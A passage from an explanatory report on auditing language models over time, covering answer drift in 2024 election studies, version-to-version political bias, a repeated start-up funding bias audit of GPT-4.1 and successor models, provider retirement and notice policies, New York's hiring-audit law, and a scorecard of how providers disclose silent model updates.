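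An answer that stays the same can also become wrong when the facts change. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without search declined to predict the vote, giving as one reason that Harris was "not currently the Democratic nominee". That was true until 5 August, when the party nominated her. A team scoring the model's accuracy would have recorded a new error that day, even though the model had not changed.

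### Unexplained changes on 3 and 24 September

To look for changes across thousands of questions, Cen and colleagues used a program that converts a text into 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to the same question over the whole study. For the models without search, the distance jumped on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October.

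A change of snapshot caused the October jump, which appeared only in GPT-4o. The team accessed that model through an alias, which OpenAI switched from the May snapshot to the August one that day or the next. The team found no explanation for the other two jumps.

Several OpenAI and Anthropic models changed on 3 September, which is odd because competing companies are unlikely to update several models on the same day, and the team had requested dated snapshots of at least two of the Claude models. The cause may have been in the team's own software. The team's identifier for Perplexity's model also changed that day, so somebody probably edited the program around then, and the edit may have affected other requests. This is a guess, and it does not explain why Gemini stayed the same. The team could have tested it by running an open-weight model on its own computer through the same program. If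 that model's answers had also jumped, the cause must have been on the team's side.

The changes were also small. When asked to predict the vote by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began "It's not possible to accurately predict" before 3 September and "I apologize, but I cannot predict" afterwards. The distance measure picks up both new wording for a refusal and new opinions about a candidate, so someone has to read the answers to tell which changed.

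Measuring how far answers are from the study's average hides some changes. If a model gives one answer for the first half of the study and another for the second half, both are equally far from the average, and the graph stays flat. A permanent change around 17 September, the middle of the study, would have been almost invisible, and the one on 24 September was probably larger than it looks. Measuring the distance from the first week's answers would avoid this.

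Answers also fluctuated from day to day, most of all in Gemini. The researchers rule out randomness in the models because they had set the temperature to zero, and conclude that the cause is not well understood. But hosted models often vary even at temperature zero, so ordinary non-determinism is the most likely explanation.

Some of the apparent changes came from a limit on answer length. To save money, the team cut off every answer after 128 tokens, and models with search often reached that limit while still restating the question. Incomplete answers from GPT-4o with search became more common in mid-October, which may have caused another jump in its results. The limit may also be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked more stable with search than without it, since answers that stop before reaching the point tend to look alike.

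### How consistent the models were

Every model without search gave somewhat different answers when the user mentioned a party, gender or ethnicity. For instance, when the user said they were a Republican, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary of the healthcare debate put Republican priorities first. Gemini was the most sensitive to these details and GPT-4 usually the least.

Many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers inferred predictions indirectly. They asked each model how all voters would answer an exit-poll question, and then how each candidate's voters would. The figure for all voters has to lie between the figures for the groups. If 30% of Trump voters and 50% of Harris voters expect life to improve for the next generation, the overall figure cannot be 25%. On that question, GPT-4o gave a lower figure for all voters than for Trump, Harris or Biden voters. Where the figures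 were consistent, the implied winner depended on the subject. Answers about climate change and education implied a Democratic win, while answers about how well the federal government was working implied a Trump win.

The researchers also compared the adjectives that models linked to each candidate before and after Harris's nomination. Biden's scores fell on almost every adjective. But the averages combine models with and without search, and only those with search could have retrieved news of the nomination. If Biden's scores also fell among models without search, the news cannot be the reason. Separate averages would show whether they did, and anyone can still calculate them from the public data.

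Cen and colleagues list several limits. The models they tested predate those that reason before answering, they did not study how the answers affected voters, and they used a fixed survey, so they could not follow up surprising answers. Data collection ended on 12 November, so the results cannot show whether companies relaxed their election rules over the following winter.

### Comparing versions instead of dates

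Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, compare model snapshots to avoid the problem of a changing world. Their framework requires a dated identifier for every model, several prompts for each question, and a statistical test for differences between versions. They applied it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, collected 4,000 answers, and found that newer versions appeared less left-leaning.

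An auditor can test all the available snapshots in the same week, so no news comes between one test and the next. Using several prompts helps show whether a result depends on the wording. The method shows how versions differ, but not what the public was told on a given date.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024), shows how hard it can be to interpret such a shift. The researchers gave both models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements, 100 times each. On the economic scale, where negative scores are left-wing, GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 and GPT-4 −5.40. If you picked one run of each model at random, GPT-4 would be further right about 91% of the time.

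But GPT-4 also chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for only 3% of statements, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5. If strong answers count for more in the score, a model could move towards the centre while agreeing and disagreeing with the same statements. Reporting the share of left-leaning answers separately from their strength would help.

For *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation, and put them to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models mostly stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also hedged more over time. As with GPT-4, this might explain some of the drift if the answers started a little left of centre, since hedging would move them towards the centre.

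Questions based on real regulations stay close to what people argue about, but the regulations can change during the study. The US government imposed tariffs on almost all imports in 2025. Vasilyev (2026) notes in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* that these tariffs lost their legal basis in 2026 and that the government reimposed them under other laws. If a model changed its answer about the tariffs that year, the reason may simply be that its information was up to date. Auditors could pair each question about a current rule with a control question about a rule that ended years ago.

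### What people see in the chat window

All the election answers came through APIs, while most people use chatbots. Cen and colleagues accept that chatbots often behave differently, but decided they could not test them properly. Companies limited the number of messages, and a chatbot might have adapted its answers to earlier conversations, so the team would have needed new accounts every day.

Vasilyev ran a much smaller survey from 13 September to 12 October 2026, before the US midterm elections, using the ordinary chat windows of Mistral, Gemini and Claude, with Claude in three configurations. Twice a day, each chatbot scored 40 past presidential actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country and rated 15 hypothetical reforms. Putting each list into a single prompt kept the work to 20 chats a day, which one person can manage.

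The latest of the 40 actions dated from January 2026, so a month of news should hardly have affected the scores, and the whole list worked as a control. Three services nevertheless changed:

- **Claude Opus 5** became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. It gave a score of zero to 8% of the actions at one setting and 14% at another, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. Nothing in the chat window or in Anthropic's published system prompt explained this.
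- **Mistral's** average confidence in its scores for the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 when the company moved the account to a new version of its chat product. The main visible signs were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one.
- **Claude Sonnet 5** gave a different date for the end of its training data on six days, and on those days it wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested.

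An API audit would probably have missed the Mistral change, because it came with a new chat product. The Opus episode lasted about a week, so a monthly audit of any kind could easily have missed it.

Despite these changes, the chatbots' broad judgements stayed nearly the same. For most of them, scores 25 days apart differed less than scores from two companies' chatbots on the same day. Vasilyev also changed the order of the list every day, and this alone seems to have shifted the scores by about 0.1 to 0.2 points. An auditor who wants to measure small changes should keep the order fixed, or use several orders in every round.

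These were temporary chats, in which the chatbot knew nothing about the user, so ordinary users may get different answers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. Claude took a position on abortion 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, agreed with conservative users on abortion but, unlike Grok 3, not with liberal ones. An audit that uses only anonymous users could not detect either pattern. Adding a liberal and a conservative user to every round would help, but the audit would cost about three times as much.

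### A permanent monitor

Metaxa and Engler want to replace occasional studies with a permanent record. They propose systems that would ask many models questions on a wide range of topics, daily or weekly, in different languages and on different devices, and save all the answers. They compare this to the panel surveys, often government-funded, that social scientists use to follow the same families or workers for decades.

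Metaxa and Engler want foundations and universities to build shared systems, and a future US administration to fund the work through the National Science Foundation. They think monitoring should be part of the job of any future US technology regulator, and they ask legislators to protect auditors from lawsuits. AI companies could help by making access cheaper, but Metaxa and Engler would not rely on them for data, because social media companies have repeatedly restricted what researchers can see.

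They call cost the most immediate barrier but give no budget. A rough estimate can be made from the election study. Asking its 573 questions 20 times each would take about as many requests as one day of the study, and each day cost around $400. Doing this weekly for a year would therefore cost about $22,000 for 12 models, or about $220,000 in ten languages. This assumes short answers at 2024 prices and leaves out salaries, which would probably be the largest expense.

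The main argument for collecting a chatbot's answers before anyone knows how they will be used is that they cannot be collected later. If researchers come to suspect in 2027 that a chatbot misled voters in 2026, they cannot query the 2026 version of the service. A surviving snapshot of the model would help only partly, because the rest of the service, including the pages the chatbot found through search, may have changed. Users may still have their own conversations, but Metaxa and Engler point out that efforts to collect these have been isolated and short.

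A permanent monitor would still miss any question that nobody thought to include. Cen and colleagues planned their survey around Biden and Trump, and added Harris on 23 July, two days after Biden withdrew. Their data cannot show how the models described Harris before then, or whether companies changed anything when she became the likely nominee. They never named a vice-presidential candidate. They kept asking about Biden to keep the series unbroken, so a quarter of their exit-poll questions concerned the views of people who would vote for a candidate no longer in the race.

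Researchers could reduce this problem by asking models about more people than seem important at the time, such as every governor and senator, even if only once a month. They would never use most of the answers, but collecting them would be cheap, and one of those politicians might be a presidential candidate by the next election.

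## A bias audit repeated after one year

Cen and colleagues followed the same 12 models for almost four months. An audit that lasts a year or more will often outlast the models it began with. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models for bias in September 2025 and returned to them exactly one year later. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service, and its pattern of preferences had probably changed.

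The test imitated a venture capital fund that uses a language model to screen start-ups. The model had to act as an experienced investor, read a short pitch for a language-learning app, and decide whether to invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university varied between prompts.

Facchini used three female and three male names from each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Each founder had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, or at a less prestigious university in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). The 36 names and six universities make 216 founders, and each model judged every founder 25 times, or 5,400 calls per run.

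| Round | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

A Harvard degree is not a legally protected characteristic, and an investor may have good reasons to value one. Facchini takes no position on whether the preference is unfair. University prestige suited the study because models respond to it strongly, which makes a change easier to detect. The names are a weaker part of the design because ChatGPT generated them and nobody checked whether people associate them with the intended groups.

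This audit is much cheaper to repeat than most of those above. The model replies with one line containing a number, so nobody has to read or grade the replies. If a prompt takes about 250 tokens, one run of 5,400 calls to GPT-4.1 costs about $3 at OpenAI's standard price.

### Cohen's d

Facchini measures the size of each preference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary:

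d = (average for one group − average for the other) / standard deviation

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from the elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. Its offers averaged about €121,000, with a standard deviation of about €36,000, so the gap was 0.47 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

Dividing by the standard deviation lets auditors compare models that offer very different sums, but it can also mislead. Between two versions of Mistral's large model, d for an elite university rose from 0.23 to 0.51, while the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The newer model's offers varied much less, so a smaller gap produced a larger d. Auditors should report both d and the gap in euros.

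### Three of the four models disappear

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit can go out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but serves it differently, for example with a new safety filter, different hardware or new default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name.

Three of the four original models were lost to product drift within nine months. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, and Mistral retired its November 2024 large model the day before. Facchini had accessed the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, through Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. Together AI removed V3.1 from its shared service on 14 May, according to *Deprecations*, its list of withdrawn models. Customers can still run V3.1 there on hardware rented by the minute, so a second audit was possible but would have needed a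 different set-up.

OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February with 15 days' notice, but left it available to developers through the API. From then on, an API audit of GPT-4.1 tested a model that ChatGPT users could no longer choose.

A provider can also prevent new audits without retiring a model. In September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. A researcher who has never used one of these models can no longer start testing it, even to check someone else's published result.

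### How much did GPT-4.1 change?

The next table gives d for the nine effects that Facchini tracked in GPT-4.1. It compares the five groups of names with White American names, and the foreign universities with American ones.

| Effect | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
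| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Whether these changes are statistically significant depends on what counts as one observation. If each of the 5,400 calls per run counts separately, four of the yearly changes are significant: those for elite universities, French names, Chinese universities and British universities.

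The stricter test counts founder names rather than responses. The French result rests on six names, and GPT-4.1 may respond to "Pierre Thomas" for reasons that have nothing to do with France. Asking about him another thousand times would measure the model's treatment of that name more precisely, but not its treatment of French founders in general. With only 36 names, chance could explain much larger differences. The change for French names has a p-value of 0.015 on this test, meaning that a change at least this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. Because Facchini tested nine effects, the smallest p-value must be multiplied by nine, which gives about 0.13, so none of the nine changes is statistically significant on its own.

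A joint test of whether all nine changes together are larger than chance would produce gave p = 0.005. This does not contradict the individual results, because several moderate changes can be unlikely as a group even if each could easily be chance. But the p-value is probably somewhat too small, because it comes from a standard formula. Facchini used simulations for the individual tests because such formulas are unreliable with so few names.

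The five-week repeat is a better guide, and serves much the same purpose as the null test in the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between September and October 2026, the nine effects moved by an average of 0.04, about as much as random variation between calls would move them if nothing had changed. Over the year before, they had moved by an average of 0.13, roughly three times as much.

Facchini reports that the elite premium changed ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks. That ratio is not very informative, because the five-week change happened to be close to zero, and a single repeat cannot show how much runs normally differ. Over the same five weeks, the premium rose by 0.17 in Claude Fable 5.1 and fell by 0.17 in GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-4.1 sometimes varies that much, a yearly change of 0.10 is within its normal variation.

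The change for French names is harder to dismiss. Facchini used the same six names on each date, so the number of calls is a reasonable sample size for testing whether GPT-4.1 itself had changed. On that basis, the fall from 0.30 to zero is about five standard errors, so GPT-4.1 probably did respond differently to these prompts in 2026. There is much less evidence that it had lost a general preference for French founders, and little that it gave less weight to elite universities.

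Even the fall in the elite premium may come from a single pair of universities, Harvard and Utah. The gap between them shrank from €29,269 to €17,629, while the British and Chinese gaps barely moved. Facchini found this by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs confirmation.

Monthly runs would have shown how much GPT-4.1 normally varies and roughly when the preference for French names disappeared. At about $3 each, they would have cost around $40 for the year.

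### What the first round failed to record

An API response usually includes the name of the model that produced it. Facchini's program saved that name in both 2026 rounds but not in the first round, in September 2025. Old bills show about the right amount of use for three of the four original models. The fourth was GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 answered in the first round is the saved code that requested it.

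The program saved every prompt to a file in each round. The files from September 2025 and September 2026 are byte-for-byte identical, so a change in the prompts' wording cannot explain the results.

A change elsewhere in the program is unlikely but possible, because someone had edited it by the second round to log model names and retry failed calls. Facchini kept the code, software and settings the same between September and October 2026, so the five-week comparison is better controlled than the one-year comparison it is supposed to calibrate.

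Facchini interprets the change in GPT-4.1 as version drift but cannot rule out that OpenAI replaced the model. Changes to OpenAI's infrastructure are a possible cause. The company reports in its documentation that it makes such changes a few times a year and that they can alter a model's output, but it does not give their dates.

Logging the name would not have settled the question either. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October 2026, but the share of its offers of exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. Anthropic promises not to change its fixed versions, but the promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026 it put the earlier Claude Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter.

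### What the successors inherited

When a provider retires a model, a fund has to move its screening tool to another one, usually the successor the provider recommends. Facchini tested a successor to each original model:

| Original and successor | Elite premium in euros | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
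| DeepSeek-V3.1 → DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Large (2024) → Mistral Large 3 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

The first row compares two models tested on the same day in September 2026. The other rows compare measurements taken a year apart. Every successor still favoured the elite universities, but only the change in DeepSeek's premium was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

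DeepSeek's preference also changed form. V3.1 funded about 62% of founders from elite universities and 56% of the others, but the elite founders it funded received €30,435 more. V4-Pro funded about 91% and 57%, and the gap among funded founders was €9,403. Across all founders, funded or not, the average elite founder's advantage more than doubled, because V4-Pro was much more likely to reject the others. An auditor who looked only at the size of investments would have reported that the preference had shrunk by more than two-thirds.

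The averages in the table count a rejection as zero euros, which avoids this mistake. An auditor who repeats a test should plan to measure both the decision and the amount, since a bias can shift from one to the other when the model changes.

The successors also could not all run with the same settings. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 where possible, but Claude does not accept a temperature setting, and Google began phasing it out in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered with reasoning switched off, while the newer Gemini models always reason. Some differences between original and successor may come from these settings. An auditor often cannot remove those differences, because the provider no longer offers the old settings.

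Successor models don't last long either. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and Facchini audited it on 14 September. From 8 October, 24 days after the audit, Google redirected all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Facchini requested 3.8 Flash directly in October, the elite premium was 0.61, compared with 0.41 for 3.7 Flash. Mistral's *Models Overview* already lists Mistral Large 3 among its deprecated and retired models.

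### How much warning providers give

Facchini read the policies and contracts of the five model providers and Together AI in October 2026. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or sets a notice period for retiring it. The notice periods are in documentation, which a provider can edit at any time:

| Company | Notice promised for standard models | Notice given for models in the study |
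|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large (2024) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Unknown for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in two cases, and both companies gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. Mistral promises six months' notice in its *Model lifecycle policy*, but it marked the 2024 model as deprecated on 27 February 2026, three months before retiring it.

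Two cases are too few to show how reliable the promises are. OpenAI's schedule gives a full six months for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and o3. Mistral may also have adopted its six-month rule after February, since Facchini read the policy eight months later. Because companies can edit these pages, an outsider needs a saved copy from the right date to prove that a company broke its promise.

Model retirements will soon limit what anyone can check in AI Watchman too. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 a month later. Dai and colleagues never sent GPT-5 the two abortion pages repeatedly, and after its shutdown no one will be able to do so through the standard API. Some developers can arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown through OpenAI's sales team. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, but auditors could use them for future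 tests only if Anthropic also gave them access.

### New York's one-year audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to audit hiring software for bias. The law covers software that substantially helps an employer screen candidates for a job or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer can rely on an audit for one year.

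Facchini's imaginary fund makes investments, so the law would not apply to it, but the same models could be used in a hiring tool. An audit from 14 September 2025 would have remained valid until the following September. Three of the four models would no longer have been available by the start of June, so for more than three months the employer could have cited a valid audit of a model it no longer used. None of the notice periods is close to a year, so an employer cannot know at the time of an audit whether the model will remain available for as long as the audit is valid.

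The city's guidance does not address whether a tool counts as new when its model changes. Employers must publish the audit's date, data source and results, but the guidance does not require them to name the model. A job applicant therefore cannot tell from the summary whether the audited model is still in use.

The audits normally use records of real applicants from when the tool was in use. If the provider replaced the model halfway through, the audit would average the decisions of two models and might accurately describe neither. New York's audits report an impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most selected group. University prestige is not one of the law's categories, but if it were, the ratio would have been about 0.89 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 0.63 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. An audit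 that drew half its records from each model would give about 0.74, which understates the problem with the newer model, which is the one in use.

The law also makes the employer responsible for the audit, even though the model's provider decides when to change the model. The software vendor, which sits between the two, is not responsible for the audit either. Employers could ask in their contracts for notice of changes, but the vendor can only pass on the notice it receives from the provider. The law does not require any particular action when an audit finds a disparity, although other anti-discrimination laws may.

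### Evidence anchoring

Facchini proposes a theory of "evidence anchoring", in which an old audit's value as evidence depends on whether the measured property is specific to one model and on who controls changes to that model. Many models may share a flaw because they learned from similar data. The organisation accountable for the system may control the model, as when a bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers, or it may rent the model from a provider.

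In the case Facchini studied, the bias was shared and the organisation rented its model from a provider. According to the theory, the bias will persist when the provider changes the model, but the audit will no longer apply because it measured only the old one. The organisation does not control the model and cannot tell from the audit or the model's answers when it changed, so it ends up defending the model with evidence that may be out of date.

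The results fit this account, but they were not a demanding test of it. Facchini developed it after collecting the first two rounds. It predicts that a model's effects will change but not how they will change, and with 5,400 calls per run, a test can detect small differences between almost any two models. The October round was a fairer test because Facchini had already predicted that elite universities would have an advantage for every model and pitch. This held in 33 of the 36 combinations of six models and six pitches, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

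If the bias is shared, one remedy is to audit a whole class of models, including each provider's successive versions. The finding that models favour founders from elite universities would still have held a year later. But the size of the preference ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 for the same pitch, so a fund could not use the general finding to estimate the bias in its own tool. The fund would know to look for a problem but would have to test its own model to find out how serious the problem is.

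The other remedy is to give the organisation more control. Facchini suggests that regulators require providers to give notice, keep fixed versions stable and identify the exact version in every response. Auditors would then repeat the test whenever a model changed instead of once a year. A retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the technical label on a response would trigger a new audit.

This would work well for a retirement with three months' notice, at least for a test that costs a few dollars. It would be much harder for an audit like the EBU and BBC's, in which journalists needed two months just to grade the answers. It would also come too late for a redirect like the one in October, which Google announced in its changelog on the day it took effect. Organisations would need permission to keep using the old model until they had tested the new one, or would have to switch off the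 tool in the meantime.

Auditing only after announcements would have missed the apparent change in GPT-4.1, because OpenAI announced nothing that Facchini could connect to it. The yearly audit that Facchini criticises would have detected it, though up to a year late. It would be better to run a full audit after every announced change and a short, frequent test for unannounced ones. Facchini also recommends that organisations test continuously, but most of the policy proposals depend on the provider disclosing that something has happened.

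### Twelve models that nobody can withdraw

An auditor who downloads an open-weight model avoids both kinds of drift. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 downloaded models, three successive releases each from the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. It used 200 questions from each of five tests, covering common misconceptions, social stereotypes, toxic language and excessive refusal. With three wordings of each prompt, this came to 180 evaluations and 36,000 answers.

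Anyone who has downloaded the study's models can keep using them after a hosting service replaces or removes them. Together AI now redirects requests for the third Mistral model in the study, which has 7 billion parameters, to a newer one with 14 billion. It classes this as an upgrade within the same line, for which its policy requires only three days' notice. It has also removed at least four of the other models from its shared service.

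But old scores still did not describe new releases. Between one release and the next, a model's score on a test moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down. Fan and colleagues estimate that chance alone would have produced an average of 2.2. The families differed considerably:

| Family | Average change between releases | Largest change on one test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.3 points | −26.6 (misconceptions) |
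| Yi | 8.6 points | +15.5 (stereotypes) |
| Gemma | 8.3 points | +34.7 (stereotypes) |
| Mistral | 3.7 points | +6.5 (stereotypes and toxic language) |

Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse, so a buyer could not assume that a newer release was at least as good as the tested one. The average change was about the same, 7.7 points, when both releases had the same number of parameters. Fan and colleagues recommend repeating the tests for every release that changes the weights, the size, the training method or the way the model processes text. They reject a fixed interval because the gaps between releases ranged from less than a month to about nine months. Their recommendation is close to Facchini's proposal, but it is easier to follow when a new release is a separate download that nobody can install without the user's knowledge.

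The comparison with chance is approximate. Fan and colleagues calculated it as if each model had answered a separate set of questions, but all the models answered the same ones. Using the same questions usually makes a comparison more precise, but the three wordings of each question are not independent of each other, which makes it less precise. Fan and colleagues therefore compare only the sizes of 8.0 and 2.2 and do not claim statistical significance.

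Some of the drift may also come from how the answers were scored. A program looked for the letter of the chosen option, and the models could write no more than 64 tokens. One of the three prompts asked for reasoning first, so a newer model that gave longer explanations could run out of space before it reached an answer, and the program might then pick up a letter from the explanation. This could have contributed to Qwen's fall from 51.3% to 24.7% on the test of misconceptions. If so, it would resemble the problem with GPT-4's code in 2023, where a change in formatting looked like a loss of ability. Reading a few dozen answers would show whether the program had misread them.

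Fan and colleagues saved only the number of correct answers for each model, test and wording, so nobody can see which questions a new release began to get wrong. They have since changed their program to save everything. Four of the five tests were non-standard versions, so their scores are not directly comparable with published ones. In the safety tests, models had to give a classification, such as whether to refuse a request, and a model may behave differently when someone actually makes the request.

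The choice of models is a more basic limit. None of the 12 models has more than 12 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues compressed them to run on modest hardware. Most people use much larger models through a company's service, with filters and system prompts that a downloaded copy lacks. An auditor who keeps an open-weight model unchanged for years can still learn nothing from it about the answers ChatGPT gave during that time.

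Downloaded models make an auditor's mistakes much easier to repair. Fan and colleagues recorded the exact version of every model and used settings that remove most randomness, so they can rerun the 36,000 questions and recover nearly all the lost answers. Facchini cannot do the same for September 2025, because a call to GPT-4.1 reaches whatever OpenAI now serves under that name.

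## What providers disclose when a served model changes

Facchini found that GPT-4.1's answers had probably changed over a year, but could not connect the change to anything OpenAI had announced. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how often outsiders face this problem. A silent update is a change that affects a model's behaviour but that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. The Scorecard covers nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

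It has 29 questions about these providers, on topics like version names, changelogs (public lists of changes), safety reports and terms of use. Four more questions concern seven hosting services, which run models for other companies' customers: Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI, Replicate, AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex AI.

One person assigned all the scores, using public documents and ordinary API access. A separate check compared each score with its evidence, but nobody independently scored the companies a second time. The lack of a second scoring matters little for questions such as whether a changelog exists, but more for those that require judgement, such as whether a contract restricts testing. A company also scored zero for anything it did internally but did not disclose.

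These are the main results for the nine providers:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents versions that customers can fix in place | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Notes safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
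| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

All nine providers offer versioned model names, but only five document that a customer can stay on a version that will not change without notice. An auditor who chose a model with a date in its name from one of the other four would have no written assurance that it stayed the same between audit rounds.

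Changelogs mostly record new models and new prices. Auditors most need notes on how an existing model's behaviour has changed, but most of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall assessed publish none. They give the number that do as four in their text, but as three in the score printed beside it.

Providers disclose even less to chatbot users. Seven of the nine providers also run a chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses at a given time. Only Mistral includes chatbot changes in its developer changelog.

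The Scorecard covers a single period, so it cannot show whether disclosure is improving. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), part of an annual series that scores AI developers on openness, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But that edition introduced new indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so some of the fall may come from these changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest tracking simpler quantities, such as the share of released versions that never appear in a changelog, which would require someone to save the providers' pages continuously.

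### GPT-5's system card and the name "deepseek-chat"

A system card is a report that a company publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for variants it calls "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", neither of which is a dated snapshot. Developers can request a dated snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", through the API, but the card does not link that name to any of the scores.

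If an auditor repeats one of OpenAI's safety tests on that snapshot and gets a worse result, the model may have changed since the original test. OpenAI may also have tested a different version, or the same version with a different system prompt or filter. The auditor cannot rule out any of these explanations, so the published score is a poor baseline for a longitudinal audit, even though it is one of the few measurements from the day of release.

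Abraham and Bucknall describe this as a broken chain of custody. In court, a chain of custody is the record showing that a piece of evidence is the same object the police collected. They looked for links between the name the API returns, the snapshot in the safety report, and the content policy that applied to it. Anthropic came closest, stating in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the tests used the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. But some of the card's scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so they do not describe the released model.

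No provider ties its content policy to a model version either, but this matters less. Documents such as OpenAI's Usage Policies mainly cover what customers may do with the service, and one set of rules can reasonably cover every model. An auditor studying refusals would learn more from a dated record of changes to the safety filter.

DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases under the single alias "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months, or about one every two months. AI Watchman used this alias throughout its summer of testing, long enough for about one change of model at that rate. An auditor could use the notes to match each response to a release afterwards, but only if they had saved the date of the response as well as the model name.

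The same model name can also mean different things at different companies. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. AWS Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it. An auditor could have used Bedrock to extend a series over those months, but would first have needed to run both services side by side to see whether switching changed the answers.

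### Identifying a model by its contents

Replicate, one of the seven hosting services, identifies each version of a model by a content hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so an auditor who wrote down a version's hash in September 2025 could request exactly that version a year later, as long as Replicate still offered it.

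Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed identification is practical. Of the seven, only Together AI states how far it has compressed each model's weights. For example, it says it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing its format. Abraham and Bucknall similarly argue that since one host can publish this information, the others have chosen not to.

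A hash shows which files a name refers to, but the auditor still has to trust that the host is running those files. The auditor also has to trust the model field in an ordinary API response, because the provider fills it in.

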